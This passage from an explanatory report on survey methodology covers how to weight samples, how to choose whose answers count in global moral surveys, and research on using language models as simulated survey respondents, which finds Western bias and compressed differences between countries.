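Suppose older people and people without a degree each make up 50% of the population but only 20% of the sample, so each group gets a weight of 2.5. Multiplying the two weights gives an older person without a degree a weight of 6.25, although the correct weight is 4. After weighting, older people make up about 65% of the sample instead of 50%. Researchers can avoid this by weighting each combination of age and education, or by raking, which adjusts for one characteristic at a time and repeats until all the totals match the population. KorNAT's formula could overcorrect in this way in South Korea, where older people have had less schooling than younger ones.

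Lee and colleagues put the average error of their results at 5.5 percentage points, about what a random sample of 219 would give at a 90% confidence level. If weighting halved the effective sample size, which is an assumption and not a figure from the study, the error would be nearly 8 points. That figure does not include any error from differences between people who answer online surveys and people who don't.

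### Choosing whose answers count

Every weight is calculated from a population share, so researchers must decide which population the sample should resemble. The choice is fairly easy for a survey of South Korea but harder for one of the whole world, and Awad and colleagues discuss three options. They could leave the sample unweighted, with a large share of visitors from countries such as the United States, Russia and Germany. They could count every country equally, which would give Luxembourg as much influence as China. Or they could weight countries by population, which would give China and India the most influence. They considered each option justifiable and open to criticism, and left the sample unweighted in the main analysis.

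They argued that people who visit such a website may resemble the people most interested in self-driving cars and most likely to buy them early. This group would be a reasonable target for a carmaker studying its market. It is a less convincing one for a rule about whom a car should kill, because many of the people at risk are pedestrians who will never own one. Other AI systems also affect people who do not own or use them. A bank's software affects people whose loan applications it rejects, and a chatbot that writes political messages affects people who only read them.

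To see how much this choice matters, suppose that 30% of adults in country A, 60% in B and 80% in C support a rule for self-driving cars. A has 1 billion adults, B has 100 million and C has 10 million. The cars drive only in B and C. About 100 million people in A, 60 million in B and 8 million in C use other AI systems from the company that makes the cars, and in each country these users support the rule at the same rate as other adults.

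| Whose answers count equally | Share of the total from A, B and C | Support for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, as they came to the website | 20%, 60%, 20% | 58% |
| Countries | 33%, 33%, 33% | 57% |
| Adults | 90%, 9%, 1% | 33% |
| The company's users | 60%, 36%, 5% | 43% |
| Adults where the cars drive | 0%, 91%, 9% | 62% |

Every figure correctly describes some group, but the rule has majority support in three rows and minority support in two. A company that wanted to introduce the rule could defend counting countries equally, and one that opposed it could argue that each person in the world deserves an equal say. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the target population before they see the results.

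No statistical method can determine which of these populations to use. Counting adults equally follows from the idea that everyone's view matters equally, but it lets A's majority decide how cars behave on roads in B. Counting countries equally protects small ones, as voting in the UN General Assembly does, but it gives each adult in C a hundred times the weight of each adult in A. Counting users is simple for a company that has their details, but it leaves out anyone too poor to use the product. Counting those affected is the most justified choice when a rule can get people killed, but for a general-purpose chatbot it may be impossible to identify them.

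In this example, none of these choices changes the gaps between the countries. Support is 50 points higher in C than in A in every row that includes both, because weighting countries differently changes only the worldwide percentage. Researchers therefore need to publish each country's result beside that percentage, whichever weights they choose.

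## Language models as stand-ins for people who were not asked

When a survey has no answers from some group, such as older people without a degree, weighting cannot supply them. Some researchers have proposed asking a language model instead. They describe an imaginary person to the model, ask it a survey question and record the reply as that person's answer, then repeat this for as many people as they need. According to *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025), Argyle and colleagues named the method "silicon sampling" in 2023.

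In a typical version of this method, Ivetta and colleagues told a model to assume that it was a person of a certain age, sex, country, education and social class, and then asked it a question from the World Values Survey. Other researchers ask a model to estimate how a whole country would answer, or they translate the question without mentioning a country. Results from one of these methods may not hold for the others.

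### The case for simulated respondents

A model costs little to run and can answer in many languages. It can be prompted to answer as someone an internet panel could not recruit, such as a 70-year-old farmer who has never been online. Models have also had some success in reproducing known results. Argyle and colleagues found that simulated answers resembled the political attitudes of the groups described in the prompts. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) tested 20 models on moral questions from the World Values Survey, covering 55 countries, and found that the best models' answers were close to people's, though less so outside the West.

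Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked models for the percentage of people who would choose each option on 144 of the survey's questions. They compared these percentages with real answers from 66 countries and regions:

score = 1 − (average number of steps by which answers must move to match ÷ (number of options − 1))

A perfect match scores 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 0.86. However, a model can get a high score without knowing anything about a country. Suppose a country's answers to a four-option question split 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A model that gave every option 25% would be wrong by half a step per person on average, and would score 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.83.

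Liu and colleagues also used a more demanding baseline, the average of real people's answers across all the countries. For most countries, this average was closer to national opinion than the answers that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave when the prompt named no country. A researcher with no data on a country would therefore usually have estimated its opinion better from the average than from the model's answers.

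Naming the country improves the match, and so does asking in its language. The table gives average scores for the eight models.

| What the prompt contained | China, in English | China, in Chinese | Germany, in English | Germany, in German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| Instruction to answer as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
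| The same instruction and five real results from the country | 0.860 | 0.877 | 0.858 | 0.890 |

Across ten countries, using the local language improved the score in over 82% of comparisons. The languages were Spanish, Portuguese, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. The test therefore doesn't show whether Arabic or Burmese would improve the scores for Egypt and Myanmar, which were DeepSeek-R1's lowest at 0.79 each, compared with 0.90 for the United States.

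A model may also score well because it has memorised the answers. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, warn that models have very probably memorised the World Values Survey's questions and published results. A model that can recall what Germans think about divorce may still be unable to predict their views on a chatbot in a clinic, which they have never been surveyed about.

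### Whose answers the models resemble

Atari and colleagues (2023) found in *Which Humans?* that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less a model's answers resembled those of people there (a correlation of −0.70). Cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation between countries in this resemblance (0.70² = 0.49).

Wightman and colleagues found similar differences within Europe, using newer models. They gave questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, without asking them to answer as a particular kind of person. They compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models' answers were closer to those of people who had more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs, and further from those of Muslims, Orthodox Christians and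 people who were struggling financially.

These differences are small. The gap in agreement between people who felt best off and worst off was equivalent to about 0.4 points per question on a ten-option scale. The gap between Sweden, which the models matched best, and Bulgaria, which they matched worst, was about 0.9 points. Giving each country's sample the same mix of education, income and other characteristics hardly changed the differences between countries. Country and personal characteristics both matter, so a prompt that mentions only a nationality leaves out much relevant information.

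Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to choose the middle of the scale and had the highest overall agreement with people. An answer in the middle, like the even split in the example above, is seldom far from anyone's, even if few people hold that view.

### Right averages, wrong people

Even when a model reproduces the average answer to each question, it may misrepresent which answers the same people give. Suppose half of a population wants chatbots to cite religious teachings and half wants them to avoid giving moral advice. A chatbot that did both would satisfy half the population if these are the same people, but nobody if the two groups don't overlap. A simulation could get both percentages right and still not show how much the groups overlap.

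Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of error in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, using Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They simulated ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives, either by describing the group in the prompt or by using a version of the model trained further on Reddit posts from forums for that group. Both methods usually brought the answers to individual questions closer to those of real people, and the extra training had the larger effect.

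They then checked whether the simulated groups reproduced the links between answers. If real groups that value family highly also tend to respect authority, for example, the simulated groups should too. Williams and colleagues calculated these links for every pair of questions and correlated the real pattern with the simulated one. Two random halves of the real survey gave a correlation of 0.999. Describing the group in the prompt gave 0.16, and the extra training gave 0.09, although it had done better on individual questions. Both methods missed nearly all of the real pattern, though the links rest on the averages of only ten groups and a larger model might do better.

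Describing a group to the model also made the simulated people too alike, and often nearly all of them gave the same stereotyped answer. A researcher who simulated a thousand Kenyans this way could find a consensus within Kenya that does not exist. The extra training, by contrast, often produced more disagreement within a group than the survey found.

Ivetta and colleagues measured how many real people it takes to do better than a simulation. They had six models answer 15 questions as imaginary people from Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. They then drew random samples from the real survey and counted how often the sample's average was closer to the average of all respondents than the simulated average was.

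| Real people in the sample | How often they beat the simulation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

If the models were wrong by the same amount on every question, and answers followed a bell curve, 16 people would beat the models about 99% of the time. The lower figure suggests that the models came close on some questions and missed badly on others. Without real answers, a researcher cannot tell which questions the models missed badly.

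Small, skewed groups, such as three upper-class people with only primary education, also beat the models more often than not. The models' estimates were poor, so beating them doesn't show that three people are enough. Even a random sample of 16 has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points on a yes/no question. The questions were mostly about economics, and five asked about hardships such as going without food, so the results may not apply to moral values.

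### Moral differences between countries

Claims of worldwide agreement depend on the differences between countries. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) studies these differences directly, using 13 questions that the World Values Survey shares with its European counterpart. Each question asks whether an act, such as divorce or taking a bribe, is justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

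The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini the same questions in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. They asked each question ten times per language and averaged the answers. Where interviewers had used several languages, the researchers weighted the model's answers in the same proportions. Nigeria's score, for instance, is 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

The prompts never named a country or described a person, so the study shows what happens when people use a chatbot in their own language. It is only indirect evidence about simulated respondents, although a prompt that describes a person has to overcome the same tendencies in the model.

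The distance between two countries is:

distance = √(average, over the questions, of (country A's mean − country B's mean)²)

Vicario and colleagues calculated the distance between two countries once from people's answers and once from the model's, then subtracted the model's distance from the people's. A positive result means the model makes the two countries look more alike than they are. An invented example with three questions shows how this works.

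| Is it justifiable? | People in A | People in B | Model, A's language | Model, B's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 8 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Divorce | 8 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Taking a bribe | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Distance between A and B** | **3.7** | | **1.3** | |

The people's distance is √((25 + 16 + 0) ÷ 3), or 3.7, and the model's is √((1 + 4 + 0) ÷ 3), or 1.3. The model's distance is about two-thirds smaller. Unlike the cultural fixation index, this measure uses only national averages.

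The model's answers varied by language but did not preserve the differences between countries. They were closest to public opinion in English-speaking and Western European countries. The distances between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world tended to shrink, while distances within each group mostly grew slightly. A smaller number of countries moved further from most others. Noise pushes averages apart, so chance variation over ten runs could have contributed to the small increases but cannot explain the shrinkage.

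Some of the shrinkage follows from the study's design. In Kenya, 86% of the interviews were in English, so 86% of Kenya's score is identical to Britain's. The model's distance between the two countries can therefore be only 14% of its distance between Swahili and English, whatever Kenyans think. The distance between Mexico and Argentina is zero because all the interviews in both countries were in Spanish. But users experience this effect too, because a Kenyan who writes to a chatbot in English without mentioning Kenya gets the same model as a Briton.

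The results differed widely by subject. Vicario and colleagues grouped the questions by how the model's errors varied across countries.

| Subject | Model compared with people | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Civic rules:** false benefit claims, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribes | Stricter, condemning nearly everything | Almost disappear |
| **Personal and bioethical questions:** homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to the views of WEIRD countries in every language | Shrink greatly |
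| **Public order:** suicide, prostitution, the death penalty | More accepting than people outside WEIRD countries, mixed within them | No clear overall change |
| **Political violence** | Generally more accepting | Grow |

Most of the shrinkage in the gap between WEIRD countries and others comes from the personal and bioethical questions. People in WEIRD countries are more accepting of homosexuality, abortion and divorce, and the model gave answers in that range whatever the language. One passage in the paper describes the model as more restrictive on these questions than people outside WEIRD countries, which contradicts the rest of the analysis, because answers near the WEIRD level must be more permissive than opinion in less accepting countries. These questions include the one on which Jackson and Medvedev found that countries had moved furthest apart since 1981, so a researcher who relied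 on the model would miss one of the largest moral disagreements in the world.

People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers about it differed considerably between languages, perhaps because the wording suggests a riot in one language and a protest in another. A survey of simulated people could therefore show false disagreement as well as hide real disagreement.

Vicario and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, because its generation had been so widely used. Newer models may distinguish between countries better. Liu and colleagues tested newer models, as did Wightman and colleagues, but their scores compare a model with one country or group at a time, so they don't show whether the models reproduce the differences between countries.

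The same tendency could defeat the purpose of simulating people whom a survey missed. In the report's first example, a survey of graduates found a gap of 10 points between countries A and B, when the true gap was 40. Suppose the researchers simulate the missing non-graduates. The model estimates support among A's non-graduates correctly, which gives the correct national figure of 74%, but it estimates support among B's non-graduates at 60%, when the true figure is 30%. The estimate for B becomes 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 60 = 61%, and the gap between the countries becomes 13 points. This is only 3 points closer to the true gap than the original survey, yet the researchers could now claim that their sample covers every level of education.

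### Asking a model to describe other countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, a study by Aliah Zewail, Mohammad Atari and two colleagues in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, shows that naming the country does not remove the problem. The researchers asked several of OpenAI's GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. They compared the models' estimates with the answers of about 90,000 people.

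The models overestimated how strongly people hold these values overall in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They also tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

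If Nigerians actually averaged 4.2 on the questionnaire's five-point scale and Canadians 3.6, underestimating the Nigerian average by 0.3 and overestimating the Canadian one by 0.3 would make the two countries look identical. The same errors would produce a gap of 0.6 if both countries actually averaged 3.9.

Dolan reports that the researchers repeated the test in local languages, with 4,666 new participants in nine countries where English is not the main language. The models still underestimated the moral values of people outside the West. So translation does not reliably correct a model's estimates of a society's values, although it improved the match in Liu and colleagues' ten countries. A different questionnaire, with data from 63 countries, produced the same pattern.

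The human data are also limited, because most participants answered online and the researchers adjusted for age and sex but not for education. If Moroccans with less internet access differ even more from the models' predictions, the true errors are larger than the measured ones.

In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail concludes that "social scientists should not replace human participants with LLMs".

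### Uses that keep real people in the survey

Using a model to pilot a questionnaire is less risky than using it to replace respondents, because real people still give the final answers. A model can help researchers find a missing option or two questions that overlap. None of these studies tested this use, but Wightman and colleagues' results weakly suggest that it could work. They dropped eight questions because at least one model never answered them, and four of these were among the questions that people most often left unanswered. A model's refusal might therefore be a sign that a question is sensitive.

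A model is a poor substitute for test interviews, though. Its training data will have included thousands of ethics papers that use "non-maleficence", the word that puzzled Jakesch and colleagues' participants, so its answers would not have shown that the word was unclear. It also usually picks one of the options offered, so it would not have exposed a problem with Gallup's choice between "hopeful" and "worried".

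Researchers could also combine simulated answers with a small random sample of real people and use the sample to correct the model:

estimate = average simulated answer for the population + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the sample

Suppose the model predicts 60% support nationally. For a random sample of 200 people, it predicts 62% support, but only 45% are in favour when surveyed. The researchers subtract this 17-point error from the national prediction and estimate support at 43%.

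This removes the model's average error, but adds little precision unless the model predicts individuals well. At best, a sample of n real people becomes as precise as a sample of n ÷ (1 − s), where s is the share of the variation in their answers that the simulation explains. With s at 0.1, the upper limit Hu and Collier give for personal traits, the 200 people would be as precise a sample as about 222. If s were 0.5, they would be as precise as 400.

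The correction also works only for the kinds of people in the sample. If all 200 were graduates, it would measure the model's error only among graduates, and Wightman and colleagues' results suggest that the error is larger among people with less schooling. The method can make a good small survey slightly more precise, but it cannot replace people the survey failed to reach.

Liu and colleagues provide the closest evidence for mixing real and simulated data. They added five real results from a country to the prompt. When they also used the local language, this removed about an eighth of the remaining error for China and a ninth for Germany. The method requires results from a country that has already been surveyed, so it helps most where researchers want to add questions to an existing survey.

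Researchers who use survey answers to correct a model also need those answers to come from people. Ivetta and colleagues cite research in which around 34% of people used AI tools to help them answer survey questions. If participants in an online sample do this, the researchers will partly be comparing the model with itself.
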